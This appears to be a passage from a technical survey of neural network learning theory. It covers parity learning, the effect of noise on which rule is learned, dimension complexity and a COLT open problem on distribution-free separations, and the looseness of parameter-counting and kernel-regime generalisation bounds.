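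Daniely and Malach found a similar contrast in a small experiment on images, in which models classified the sum of a strip of handwritten digits as even or odd. With one digit, a ReLU network with 512 neurons was only slightly more accurate than models with fixed features. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the fixed-feature models, including a version of the same network kept in the kernel regime, barely beat guessing.

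Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere instead of random bits. The neural tangent kernel of a very wide fully connected network with standard Gaussian starting weights is rotation-invariant at any depth, meaning that it treats all directions alike. With clearly fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ, so each further degree multiplies the number of examples needed by about d.

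A single ReLU neuron is already hard for these methods because its output contains terms of arbitrarily high degree. In high dimensions, the best linear fit leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, and the best cubic fit leaves about 3.3%. A rotation-invariant kernel therefore leaves at least 27% unexplained with fewer than about d² examples, and at least 3.3% with fewer than about d⁴. Daniely and Malach note that gradient descent on a network can learn one neuron from Gaussian inputs, which are almost the same as inputs on a sphere when d is large.

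Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 100 coordinates. A model with a random, fixed first layer predicted a simple quadratic function no better than always guessing the average. The linearised network described by the neural tangent kernel learned the quadratic function but failed on a cubic one. Networks with on the order of d neurons, where d is the number of coordinates, can approximate both functions accurately, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

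All these separations hold for the particular input distributions named, and none of them shows that networks have an advantage for every distribution.

### When noisy inputs favour a simpler rule

Real inputs contain errors, and these can change which rule fits best. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from clean bits, then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained models on the noisy inputs and tested whether the models had learned the rule that labels clean inputs correctly. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one element at a time.

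For majorities of 3 or 5 bits among 20 to 50, the group trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on 2,000 examples, varying the settings and the starting weights. At modest noise levels, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM. On a parity of 4 bits among 20, transformers learned the true rule more often than LSTMs did, although many runs of both failed.

These rules are unusual because they are also the best rules for predicting the label from noisy inputs. For a parity, flipping an even number of the relevant bits leaves the label unchanged, and an even number of flips is always more likely than an odd number. With k = 4 and p = 0.2, the true rule is right on 56.5% of noisy inputs, and no other rule does better.

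A majority of four bits behaves differently. Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of the four bits are 1, and p is 0.32, as in one of the group's experiments. If exactly one noisy bit is 1, the clean input had at least two 1s with probability 54%, so the best guess is now 1. If none are 1, the best guess is still 0. The best rule for noisy inputs therefore outputs 1 unless all four bits are 0. This rule has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the majority, and is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs.

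Noise usually simplifies the best rule in this way. For a random function of many bits, n in total, the true rule has an average sensitivity of n/2. Peters and colleagues proved that the best rule for noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right)$$

which is 0.34n for p = 0.2. The group trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 7 bits among 10, with noise levels from 0 to 30%. The models' accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible, but they learned the true rule only when it was nearly the same as the best rule for noisy data. At noise levels below about 10%, the two were usually identical.

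These failures could occur without a simplicity bias, because a model that minimises its error on noisy data should prefer the rule that predicts that data best, whether or not the rule is simple. To isolate the bias, the group looked for a function where the true rule and the best rule for noisy inputs predict noisy data almost equally well. In their example, p is 0.2 and the true rule outputs 1 when three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. Direct calculation shows that the best rule for noisy inputs outputs 1 when two, three or four are 1. This rule is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate on noisy data, but its average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true rule.

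The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity allowed transformers to learn the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but only a reward fits the result. The same change usually failed for the four-bit majority function, where the simpler rule has a larger advantage on noisy data.

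The experiment supports the claim that a preference for low sensitivity can determine which rule is learned when the rules fit almost equally well. But the evidence comes from one specially chosen function, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that noise in real datasets may be too weak to make the two rules differ.

### When more varied data slows training

The earlier finding that more varied data slowed transformers comes from Paren's tests on parities of half the input bits. The transformer had three blocks and the fully connected network had three layers. Both trained with versions of Adam, but the transformer had about 35 times as many weights. In 10,000 training steps, the fully connected network reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000.

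The transformer did best with 8,000 examples. When every batch was new, it failed on inputs of 12 bits or more. The table shows its accuracy on training and test data, first with 10,000 steps for every training set and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps: training / test | 18 bits, proportional steps: training / test | 22 bits, proportional steps: training / test |
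|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% | 83% / 50% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% | 82% / 51% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% | 90% / 60% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 60% |
| 240,000 | not reported | 100% / 100% | 77% / 70% |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the smallest training set, but with 80,000 examples it learned neither the rule nor the individual labels. When the number of steps grew with the data, it learned the 18-bit task perfectly from 80,000 examples.

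Paren concludes that varied data still slow the transformer when it trains on each example equally often, because training accuracy on the 22-bit task was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000. However, the smaller set is easier to memorise, and the gap between 90% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy suggests that the transformer was memorising it. Test accuracy was higher with the larger set. The evidence that variety slows learning is much stronger when the number of steps is fixed.

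The reason for the slowdown is not established. Paren suggests that repeated examples give a clearer gradient signal, but does not measure the gradients. A planned order of training helped. With 80,000 examples, the best of three schedules used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training and then all of them.

The failure on new examples does not necessarily contradict the success of transformers in the 2022 experiments, which allowed up to 100,000 steps, counted a setting as successful if a fifth of the runs succeeded at the best learning rate, and used parities of at most four bits. Paren's transformer had to find six relevant bits among 12. There are only 924 such sets, compared with 27,405 sets of four bits among 30, but each relevant bit's effect on the parity depends on the product of five others instead of three.

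When Paren made the parities less reliable, the transformers were more robust to the noise than the fully connected networks, which often memorised the wrong labels. The fully connected networks did better on parities of many bits, and these differences grew with the size of the training set. The two kinds of network also differed in learning rate and regularisation, so the results do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

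## Whether the advantage over linear models depends on the input distribution

The proofs that networks learn parities and staircases more efficiently than linear models over fixed features all assume particular input distributions, such as uniformly random bits. *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, 2026), an open problem posed at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), asks whether such assumptions are unavoidable. Suppose gradient descent on a natural neural network learns a class of rules under every input distribution. Can a linear model of comparable size over fixed features express every rule in the class? If so, networks outperform linear models only under favorable input distributions.

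### Counting the features a linear model needs

The dimension complexity of a class, written dc, is the smallest number p for which some map φ turns each input into p features such that every rule h in the class has the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\bigl(w_h \cdot \varphi(x)\bigr)$$

All the rules share the same features and differ only in the weights w_h, and the sign must be right on every input.

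For example, XOR alone has dimension complexity 1, because x₁x₂ can itself be the feature. A linear classifier over the features 1, x₁ and x₂ can express 14 of the 16 possible rules on two bits, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding x₁x₂ as a fourth feature lets it express all 16. The class of all 16 rules has dimension complexity 4, because a linear classifier over any three features can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four inputs. For the class of all parities on d bits, dimension complexity grows exponentially with d.

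Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) restate the formal question in *VALG*. If T steps of SGD bring the expected error of a fully connected ReLU network with S weights below 1/4 for every input distribution and every rule in the class, is dc at most C·T·S, for some constant C that works for all classes? A companion question is whether dc is at most C·q/τ² when SGD is replaced with an algorithm that makes q statistical queries of tolerance τ.

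The word "natural" is needed because researchers have designed networks on which gradient descent simulates other learning algorithms, including Gaussian elimination, which learns noise-free parities efficiently under every distribution. If the question allowed such networks, the answer would clearly be no because of parities. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that training by gradient descent is no longer a meaningful restriction when such networks are allowed. Researchers strongly believe that ordinary networks cannot learn all parities efficiently on uniform bits.

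### How a different training distribution helps

Medvedev and colleagues study networks that are trained on one input distribution and tested on another. They call the change a positive distribution shift when it makes learning easier, and their first example is parities.

Suppose the training bits are independent, each with average μ, and the label y is the product of k of them. The average of yxᵢ is μ^(k−1) if bit i is relevant and μ^(k+1) if it is not. On uniform bits, μ is zero, so both averages are zero when k is at least 2. With three relevant bits and μ = 0.5, the averages are 0.25 and about 0.06, which distinguishes the relevant bits from the rest.

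This works even for parities of many bits. With 50 relevant bits out of 100 and μ = 0.99, the averages are 0.611 and 0.599, and a few hundred thousand examples are enough to tell them apart. A learner that has identified the relevant bits can then also label uniform inputs correctly. Medvedev and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a standard network can learn parities after such a shift if it trains one layer at a time. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network also learned parities of many bits.

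If the training distribution can depend on the rule, it can contain a coded description of the rule. Medvedev and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a specially designed network can decode such a description and so learn any rule that a small circuit can compute. They regard this as cheating and leave open whether standard networks can learn all such rules from well-chosen distributions. The COLT question rules out this help by requiring the network to succeed on every distribution.

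### Random features approximate most rules

The main evidence that the advantage over linear models depends on the input distribution comes from *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025). The paper considers a model with p weights trained for T steps on batches of examples, with gradients clipped to between −1 and 1 and rounded to multiples of c. Suppose this training reaches an expected squared loss of at most 1/10 for every input distribution and every rule in a class. Then, for any probability distribution over the rules, linear combinations of random features approximate most of them under every input distribution. The number of features needed is polynomial in Tp/c².

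The theorem requires bc² to be at least of order log(Tp/δ), where δ is a small allowed error. The rounding is then coarser than the random variation between batches, so it hides the influence of individual examples. Tp statistical queries with tolerance c/8 can then replace the gradient steps, so the class has a statistical query dimension of at most order Tp/c². This dimension is the largest N for which, under some input distribution, the class contains N rules with pairwise correlations of at most 1/N.

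A class with a small statistical query dimension cannot contain many rules that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, so two randomly drawn rules tend to be correlated. Karchmer and Malach use this to predict the label that an unknown rule f gives to an input z. They draw another rule g from the class and one labelled example (x, f(x)), then predict g(z)g(x)f(x). The average product of this prediction and the true label is

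$$\mathbb{E}_g\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,g(x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

which is never negative. Here g acts as a random feature, and the labelled example only determines its sign. A technique called boosting then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate weighted sum. For parities on uniform bits, the squared correlation is zero unless g equals f, so random features have almost no advantage over guessing.

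The theorem's conditions are restrictive. With c = 0.01, δ = 0.01, a million weights and 100,000 steps, the batch would need about 300,000 examples even if the hidden constant were 1. When Tp is large, the condition cannot hold for batches of one example, so the theorem does not cover that common form of SGD. Some limit on precision is unavoidable, though, because if c is below 1/(8b), gradients can contain enough information about individual examples for a specially designed model to learn parities. The bound on the number of features is also very large. It grows as the statistical query dimension to the power 24.01, so a dimension of 10 gives a bound of order 10²⁴.

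More importantly for the COLT question, the theorem concerns approximating most rules, while dimension complexity requires expressing every rule exactly. Karchmer and Malach give a class on n bits whose dimension complexity is at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))), although the number of random features needed to approximate most of its rules does not grow with n. Their theorem therefore did not rule out a negative answer.

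### A class that is easier to learn than to express

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) showed that the advantage does not depend on the input distribution for learning with statistical queries. The inputs have n = m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each rule to be learned has one conjunction per block, which requires some of that block's bits to have particular values. The rule outputs +1 if at least one conjunction holds. For example, with m = 2, a rule could output +1 when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, or when x₆ = 1.

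The lower bound on dimension complexity comes from a 2010 theorem by Razborov and Sherstov. The labels form a table with a row for each rule and a column for each input. If p features can express the class, the numbers w_h·φ(x) form a matrix of rank at most p with the same signs as the table. Razborov and Sherstov proved that, for a table of rules equivalent to part of this class, any matrix with the same signs has rank at least 2^(Ω(m)). A linear model therefore needs at least 2^(Ω(m)) features to express the class, even if its features exploit the known blocks.

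To learn the class, Patel first finds a rule that does slightly better than chance. Suppose the two labels are almost equally common. Every positive example satisfies at least one of the m conjunctions, so some conjunction holds on at least 1/(3m) of all inputs. No negative example satisfies it, so using this conjunction alone gives the right label on at least

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{5m}$$

of inputs, or 52% for m = 10. If one label is clearly more common, always predicting that label also beats chance.

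The learner has to find the conjunction, and no single conjunction matches all the labels, so it needs an agnostic algorithm, which does nearly as well as the best conjunction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren published one in 2025. On a block of m² bits, it needs 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Patel runs it on each block, chooses the most accurate result and uses boosting to reduce the error to 1%.

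The number of queries and their required precision therefore grow much more slowly than the dimension complexity, which is 2^(Ω(m)). Neither is polynomial in n, but Patel obtains a polynomial-time version by letting the rules depend on only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n bits. The number of queries is then polynomial in n, while the dimension complexity grows faster than any polynomial.

This algorithm is designed for the class and does not train a neural network. Gradient descent can also behave differently from statistical queries, so a result about networks needed a separate proof.

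### How one noisy step creates counters

Barzilai (2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under every input distribution. The network has a separate group of hidden neurons for each block. Each neuron receives its block's m² bits, coded as 0 or 1, and their negations. These 2m² inputs are called literals, and exactly m² of them equal 1. The weights start tiny and random, and the biases are spread evenly between −2m² and 2m².

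The algorithm then updates the hidden layer with a single step of sign descent on the logistic loss, using one batch of examples. While computing the gradient, it adds independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias for each example, then discards the noise.

By chance, the noise makes some neurons active on a small set U of positive examples and inactive on the rest of the batch. Suppose one of these neurons has a positive output weight. Each example in U then pushes up the weights on the literals that equal 1 in that example. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it adds exactly 1 to the weight of every literal that equals 1 in at least one example in U. The other literals, which form a set Z, have zero gradient, so their weights keep their tiny starting values.

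The total number of literals equal to 1 is always m², so adding up those outside Z is equivalent to counting those in Z and subtracting. After the step, the neuron's output is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \beta - |x|_Z + w^{(0)} \cdot x\bigr)$$

where |x|_Z is the number of literals in Z that equal 1, β is a shifted version of the neuron's starting bias, and w⁽⁰⁾·x is a small contribution from its starting weights. The neuron has become a counter.

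Suppose a block has four bits and its conjunction requires x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. If U contains two examples, with bits 1001 and 1101 in that block, the literals that never equal 1 are "not x₁", "x₃" and "not x₄". The first two correspond to violations of the conjunction. The literal "not x₄" is in Z only because both examples have x₄ = 1. Adding an example with bits 1000 removes it from Z, and the neuron then counts exactly how many requirements an input violates.

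In general, Z contains all the violations but may also contain irrelevant literals. Barzilai proves that, with high probability, the batch contains a small set U for each block such that few inputs satisfying the conjunction have more than r literals from Z equal to 1. The cutoff r is a free parameter in the proof. The output layer combines neurons with different values of β so that the result is close to zero above the cutoff. Up to the cutoff, it has to distinguish inputs with no violations from those with between 1 and r. A polynomial of degree about √r can do this, and the random initial weights vary enough for the output layer to approximate it.

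Training the output layer is a convex problem because the hidden layer no longer changes. The algorithm uses projected SGD, which keeps the output weights within a fixed distance of zero. It takes one new example per step and averages the weights over all steps. The theorem guarantees an expected classification error of at most ε for any ε below 1/4.

The cutoff determines how wide the network must be. Finding a suitable U by chance requires a width whose logarithm is about m²/r, while the polynomial requires one whose logarithm is about √r. Setting r to about m^(4/3) makes both terms about m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The final comparison is

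$$\text{training time} \le \exp\Bigl(O\bigl(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{dc} \ge 2^{\Omega(m)}$$

For large m, the dimension complexity therefore exceeds any fixed power of the training time, not just a constant multiple of it.

### How close this is to ordinary training

Barzilai regards the COLT question as settled in the negative, since training is gradient-based and the network is an ordinary ReLU network within each block. But the formal version restated by Zhang and colleagues concerns a fully connected network trained by SGD. Barzilai's network has the rule's blocks built into its connections, so it does not have to learn them. This makes the network less standard, but it does not make the comparison with linear models unfair, because the lower bound also applies to features designed around the blocks.

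The injected noise is a larger departure from ordinary training. It in effect searches at random for useful subsets of the batch, and the sign step stores the result in the weights. The proof guarantees only that a neuron becomes useful with a probability of at least exp(−O(m^(2/3) log(m/ε))), so the network is made wide enough that some neurons are likely to succeed. Training the layers separately also avoids the interactions between them that make ordinary training hard to analyse. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without injected noise can achieve a similar separation.

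The result is also purely asymptotic. With d = m³ input bits, the bound on training time is exponential in roughly d^(2/9), not polynomial in d. Even if both hidden constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, the training-time bound would be smaller than the dimension-complexity bound only for m above about 300 million, or more than 10²⁵ input bits.

Karchmer and Malach's random-features theorem still applies to this class. Patel's algorithm implies a statistical query dimension of at most 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. By the theorem, a bound of the same form holds for the number of random features needed to approximate most of the rules. The large gap arises because dimension complexity requires the linear model to express every rule exactly, whereas the network only has to reach error ε.

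### An earlier separation for real-valued rules

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, had already announced a distribution-free separation from kernel methods. Their targets have the form

$$H(x) = F(x) + \alpha\, G(F(x))$$

where F is a simple function, G makes a more complicated one from its outputs, and α is small. In their hardest examples, F selects k hidden bits and G multiplies them together. The simple part of the target therefore reveals which bits the product needs, much as the first terms of a staircase do.

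Ordinary SGD trains both hidden layers of a three-layer residual ReLU network together, while the output layer stays at its random starting values. The first hidden layer learns to approximate F, and the second uses that approximation to learn G. The network's squared error falls to about α⁴ under any input distribution, subject to mild conditions on scale. On some simple distributions, no kernel method gets below α² for at least 99% of the targets, even with as many examples as the network uses raised to the power k/2. With α = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the errors are about 10⁻⁸ for the network and 10⁻⁴ for kernels. Linear models over any fixed features also cannot get below α² if the number of features is at most the square of the network's training time.

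The guarantee for the network holds for every input distribution. Only the lower bounds assume a specific one, although Barzilai lists this work among results that make that assumption. A lower bound has to depend on the distribution, since kernels also do well on sufficiently simple inputs. One distribution on which fixed features fail is enough to show that they cannot succeed everywhere.

Allen-Zhu and Li therefore proved a distribution-free advantage for networks, using more ordinary training than Barzilai's. But their result does not answer the COLT question, which concerns two-label rules and exact linear expression. Their targets are real-valued, and their guarantee does not extend to errors much below α⁴. Their advantage is also polynomial, while Barzilai's grows faster than any polynomial.

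### An AI system's attempts at the problem

VALG is an AI research system that develops theorems and checks their proofs in natural language. Its developers tested it on nine subproblems from COLT 2026, including both versions of this question. It produced theorems that matched the full scope of the original problem for two of the nine, but only partial results on this question, all supporting a positive answer.

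One theorem applies to two-layer ReLU networks without biases learning rules that always give opposite inputs opposite labels. If the network's error on n-bit inputs is below 1/(2(n + 1)) under every distribution, a linear classifier over the original bits can express every rule in the class. For 100 bits, the error must be below about 0.5%, whereas the COLT question allows errors of up to 25%. The proof uses the earlier fact that f(x) − f(−x) is linear for such a network.

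Another theorem assumes that, with high probability, no neuron switches between active and inactive on any input during training. The network then acts as a linear model over features fixed at the start, and the number of features is polynomial if the depth is bounded. This assumption excludes the kind of feature learning in Barzilai's network, where one large step changes which inputs activate the neurons.

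For statistical queries, VALG assumed that the learner's average predictions all lie in a space of polynomial dimension, and derived a polynomial bound on dimension complexity. The derivation depends mainly on this assumption, which Patel's result implies is false for his class. Zhang and colleagues say it remains to prove that the corresponding space always has dimension at most C·q/τ². Patel's class is a counterexample to that claim too, because such a bound would give the class a much smaller dimension complexity than it has.

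## The gap between guarantees and what small networks do

Theory can fail to explain experimental results for different reasons. A theorem may apply to a network but give an error bound too loose to be informative. A network may reliably do something that nobody has proved it will do. Or a proof may cover only a version of gradient descent that hardly anyone uses.

### Counting parameters

Take a two-layer ReLU network with 50 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. It has 5,000 input weights, 100 output weights and 101 biases, which makes 5,201 parameters. Classical theory measures flexibility by counting the ways in which networks of this shape can label a set of inputs. Let Π(m) be the largest such count for any m inputs. If a network fits n random training examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new inputs is at most

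$$\frac{2}{n}\Bigl[\log_2\Pi(2n) + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigr]$$

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved an upper limit on Π. For this network and at least 5,151 examples, it works out as

$$\log_2\Pi(2n) \le 2 + 5100\,\log_2(0.213\,n) + 5201\,\log_2(0.00418\,n)$$

With 10,000 training examples, the bound on the error is about 1,700%, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100%. The bound drops below 100% only at about 270,000 examples. It is 31% at a million and reaches 10% at about 3.4 million.

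The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given shape can label in every possible way. The same paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 137,000 for this network, so the theory does not rule out that it could fit any labels on 10,000 inputs.

Real networks do much better than these bounds guarantee. In the slab experiments, fully connected networks reached 100% test accuracy from 40,000 examples with about 50 coordinates. The bound for the 100-neuron network at that size is 525%. Barak and colleagues provide a comparison at a known width. Their networks with 30 inputs and 100 ReLU neurons learned parities of up to four bits within 100,000 steps, even with one new example per step. They counted a run as successful when the network classified all 8,192 test examples correctly. Passing one such test shows with 99% confidence that the error is below 0.06%, while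 the parameter-counting bound for 100,000 examples is about 154%.

More careful counting would not help much. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for almost all combinations of size and depth, some networks have a VC dimension within a constant factor of the limit they derived. The error bound is loose because it covers every network that fits the data, including those that gradient descent never reaches. If a theorem guaranteed that training on 50 bits always ended at some three-bit parity, the bound would have to cover only 19,600 functions, and for 10,000 examples it would be 0.15%.

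### Larger networks that predict better

Doubling the number of hidden neurons roughly doubles the parameter-counting bound, yet wider networks often predict new data better. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, proved this for a task based on XOR.

Each input is a list of pairs of bits with values +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the two bits agree in at least one pair, and −1 otherwise. With a single pair, the rule is ordinary XOR. Each hidden neuron responds to every pair separately and passes on only its largest response, as in a convolutional layer followed by max pooling. The network has k neurons with output weight +1 and k with output weight −1, and two of each are enough to compute the rule.

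Pooling makes the output depend only on which of the four possible pairs occur in the input. There are 15 non-empty combinations of these pairs, so the VC dimension is at most 15 at any width. So a difference between small and large networks cannot come from the number of labellings they can express.

The difference arises because a network can fit some training sets without learning the whole rule. Suppose every positive example contains all four pairs, and every negative example contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Brutzkus and Globerson call such examples diverse. A network can then fit the training set by detecting (1, 1) and ignoring (−1, −1), but it may misclassify a new input in which (−1, −1) is the only pair with matching entries.

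The pairs the network learns to detect depend on its neurons' initial weights. Take a neuron with a positive output weight that initially responds most strongly to (1, 1). On a positive diverse example, the pooling selects (1, 1), so gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 1) to the neuron's weights. On a negative one, it subtracts a multiple of (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both are perpendicular to (1, 1), so subtracting them doesn't change the weights' component along (1, 1), and the component along (1, −1) stays small. All neurons that start closest to (1, 1) therefore end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

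A wide network almost certainly starts with neurons near every pair it needs to detect. During training, these neurons gather into a few clusters, so the extra ones duplicate existing detectors instead of adding complexity. For k of at least 120 and diverse training examples, the network learns the correct rule for every possible input with about 99.5% probability. For k = 2, it reaches zero training error but learns a wrong rule with at least about 69% probability.

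This also affects how many examples each network needs. If 98% of the examples of each class are diverse, two examples are enough for the large network to learn the rule with about 95% confidence. The small network needs at least 129 for an error below 0.5% with the same confidence, because its training set often has to include one of the rare examples that reveal its mistake. If 92% are diverse, the small network needs at least 17 for an error below 2% with 84% confidence. If 70% or less are diverse, the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference between the two networks.

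Wider networks did better in experiments even where the theorem does not guarantee that they will. Brutzkus and Globerson used 12 training examples from a distribution in which only half of the positive examples were diverse. Networks with four neurons in total fitted the training set in 62 of 100 runs, while those with 20 neurons fitted it in all 100. Among the runs that fitted the training set, wider networks also had lower test error.

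They then trained a convolutional network with 120 filters on 6,000 MNIST digits, using Adam. Most of the filters lay close to one of four cluster centres, much closer than random filters did. They also set the filters of a four-filter network to these centres and trained only its output layer and the filters' biases. This network nearly matched the large one and did better than a four-filter network trained from random weights. Four filters could therefore represent a solution nearly as good as the large network's, but training from a random start did not find one. Width likewise helped SGD but not guess-and-check in the experiments with random weights described earlier.

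### What kernel-regime guarantees prove

In the kernel regime, a network behaves almost like a linear model over fixed features, and sharp error bounds exist for such models. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharp error bound for networks with L hidden layers, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss.

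Their main assumption is that a linear classifier over these fixed features, with weights of total length 1, separates the training data. The margin γ is the smallest value of the label times this classifier's output. For n examples with d coordinates, the loss on new data, averaged over training, is then at most of order

$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2} \qquad\text{if the width is at least of order}\qquad \frac{n^3 L^{16}\, d}{\gamma^8}$$

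ignoring logarithms. Halving the error takes only about twice as many examples, and the bound grows polynomially with depth, while an earlier bound for deep networks grew exponentially. The paper's comparison with earlier work lists a required width of only L¹⁶/γ⁸. That is enough for the bound on the training loss, but the theorem about new data needs the additional factor of n³d.

Li and colleagues tested the rate on XOR with irrelevant coordinates, where 1/γ is at most of order d, so the bound is of order d²/n. They trained networks with 128 hidden neurons and measured a test error of about 0.15d²/n. One experiment used six coordinates and another used 64 examples. For six coordinates and 64 examples together, the theorem requires about 2.6 trillion neurons if its hidden constants are 1. The experiments are also a limited test of the rate, because six coordinates allow only 64 possible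 inputs, and a random sample of 64 examples contains about 63% of them.

For 50 coordinates and 10,000 examples, the measured formula would give an error of about 4%, if it still held. The theorem would require about 2 × 10²⁷ neurons. In this example the error rate is plausible, but the required width is far beyond that of real networks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for regression with the squared loss, using either gradient descent or SGD. They do not assume a margin. Instead, one number, β, describes how smooth the target is relative to the network's kernel, and another, s, describes how many of the kernel's directions matter. Up to logarithms, the error above the noise level is of order

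$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+s)}$$

which is the best rate that any method can guarantee under these assumptions. For β = ½ and s = 1, it is 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 examples if the constant is 1. The theorem for gradient descent then requires a width of at least order n^7.5, or 10³⁰ neurons.

The proof shows why so many neurons are needed. It compares the trained network with gradient descent on a linear model over the network's initial features. With T steps at learning rate η, one hidden layer and width m, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most of order

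$$\frac{(\eta T)^{7/3}}{m^{1/3}}$$

With 10³⁰ neurons, 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.2, this is about 10⁻⁷, so the network and the fixed-feature model make practically the same predictions.

Such a proof can show at most that a network does as well as a kernel method. For example, a rate of d²/n on XOR does not reflect the advantage over kernel methods that Glasgow proved for SGD.

### Following the features in early gradients

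Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, developed a method for analysing networks whose features do change. It starts from the average gradient of a hidden neuron with weights w and threshold b,

$$G(w, b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\,x\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot x > b)\,\bigr]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. This is the vector that turns neurons during early alignment. A direction counts as a gradient feature if, for a randomly initialised neuron, G is sufficiently long and points almost exactly along that direction, or directly opposite to it, with probability at least p.

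The theorem compares the trained network with the best small network whose r neurons all use gradient features. The trained network's error is at most the small network's loss, plus a term for how far the gradients deviate from the features and a term ε that shrinks with width and training. Applying the theorem to a dataset requires working out its gradient features and checking that a few neurons pointing along them can classify the data well.

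Shi and colleagues did this for several kinds of data that earlier work had treated with separate proofs. One application extends Daniely and Malach's parity problem, in which some inputs reveal the relevant bits. In the extension, the label depends on a majority vote among several parities, so the network has to learn several directions. For a single parity on uniformly random bits, the method gives a sample size of order dᵏ, the same as the theorem by Barak and colleagues.

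The general theorem still requires wide networks. If the other quantities are constants, the number of neurons grows as r⁴/(pε⁴). For r = 4, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that means about 26 million neurons, even if the constant factor is only 1. The proof also takes its features from the first gradient step. After that, the input weights move only slightly while the output layer learns to combine those features. This leaves out the process that makes staircases easy to learn, in which learning each coordinate makes the next one easier to detect.

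Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, instead look at the features at the end of training. They study regression with a penalty on large weights and measure how strongly the trained network's predictions would respond to small changes in the training labels. This gives an effective dimension D, roughly the number of directions in which the fitted network can still follow noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the expected training loss is R, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

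$$\sqrt{\frac{8RD\sigma^2}{n}} + \frac{2D\sigma^2}{n}$$

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. For example, if D = 50, n = 2,000, σ² = 0.01 and R = 0.005, the bound is 0.0037, which is informative because noise alone contributes 0.005 to the loss. In experiments on artificial and real data, estimates based on the formula closely followed the measured gaps.

This bound is narrower in scope than the parameter-counting bound because it applies to new labels for the same inputs, not to new inputs. Calculating D also requires the trained network. The bound assumes that training ends at a suitable local minimum, regardless of the path taken, so it does not explain why gradient descent finds features with a small D.

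Kharel and colleagues also count how many different patterns of active neurons occur on the training inputs, since few patterns can mean a small D. A network with 51,712 parameters had far fewer patterns than parameters. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because 2,048 training inputs can produce at most 2,048 patterns.

### Assumptions and ordinary practice

The table compares typical training with the conditions assumed in these theorems and several results from earlier sections. "Fresh" means that each step uses new examples, and "reused" means that training uses the same examples more than once.

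| Setting | Starting weights | Width | What trains | Examples | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | Random, moderate size | Often tens to thousands | All weights and biases | Reused, in small batches | Usually logistic or squared | Structure unknown |
| Brutzkus and Globerson, XOR detection | Tiny, random | At least 240 | First layer | Reused, all at once | Hinge, with a larger target for positive examples | Diverse examples |
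| Li and colleagues, kernel regime | Random, paired so that the output is zero | Order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | All but the output layer | Reused, all at once | Logistic | Separable by the initial features |
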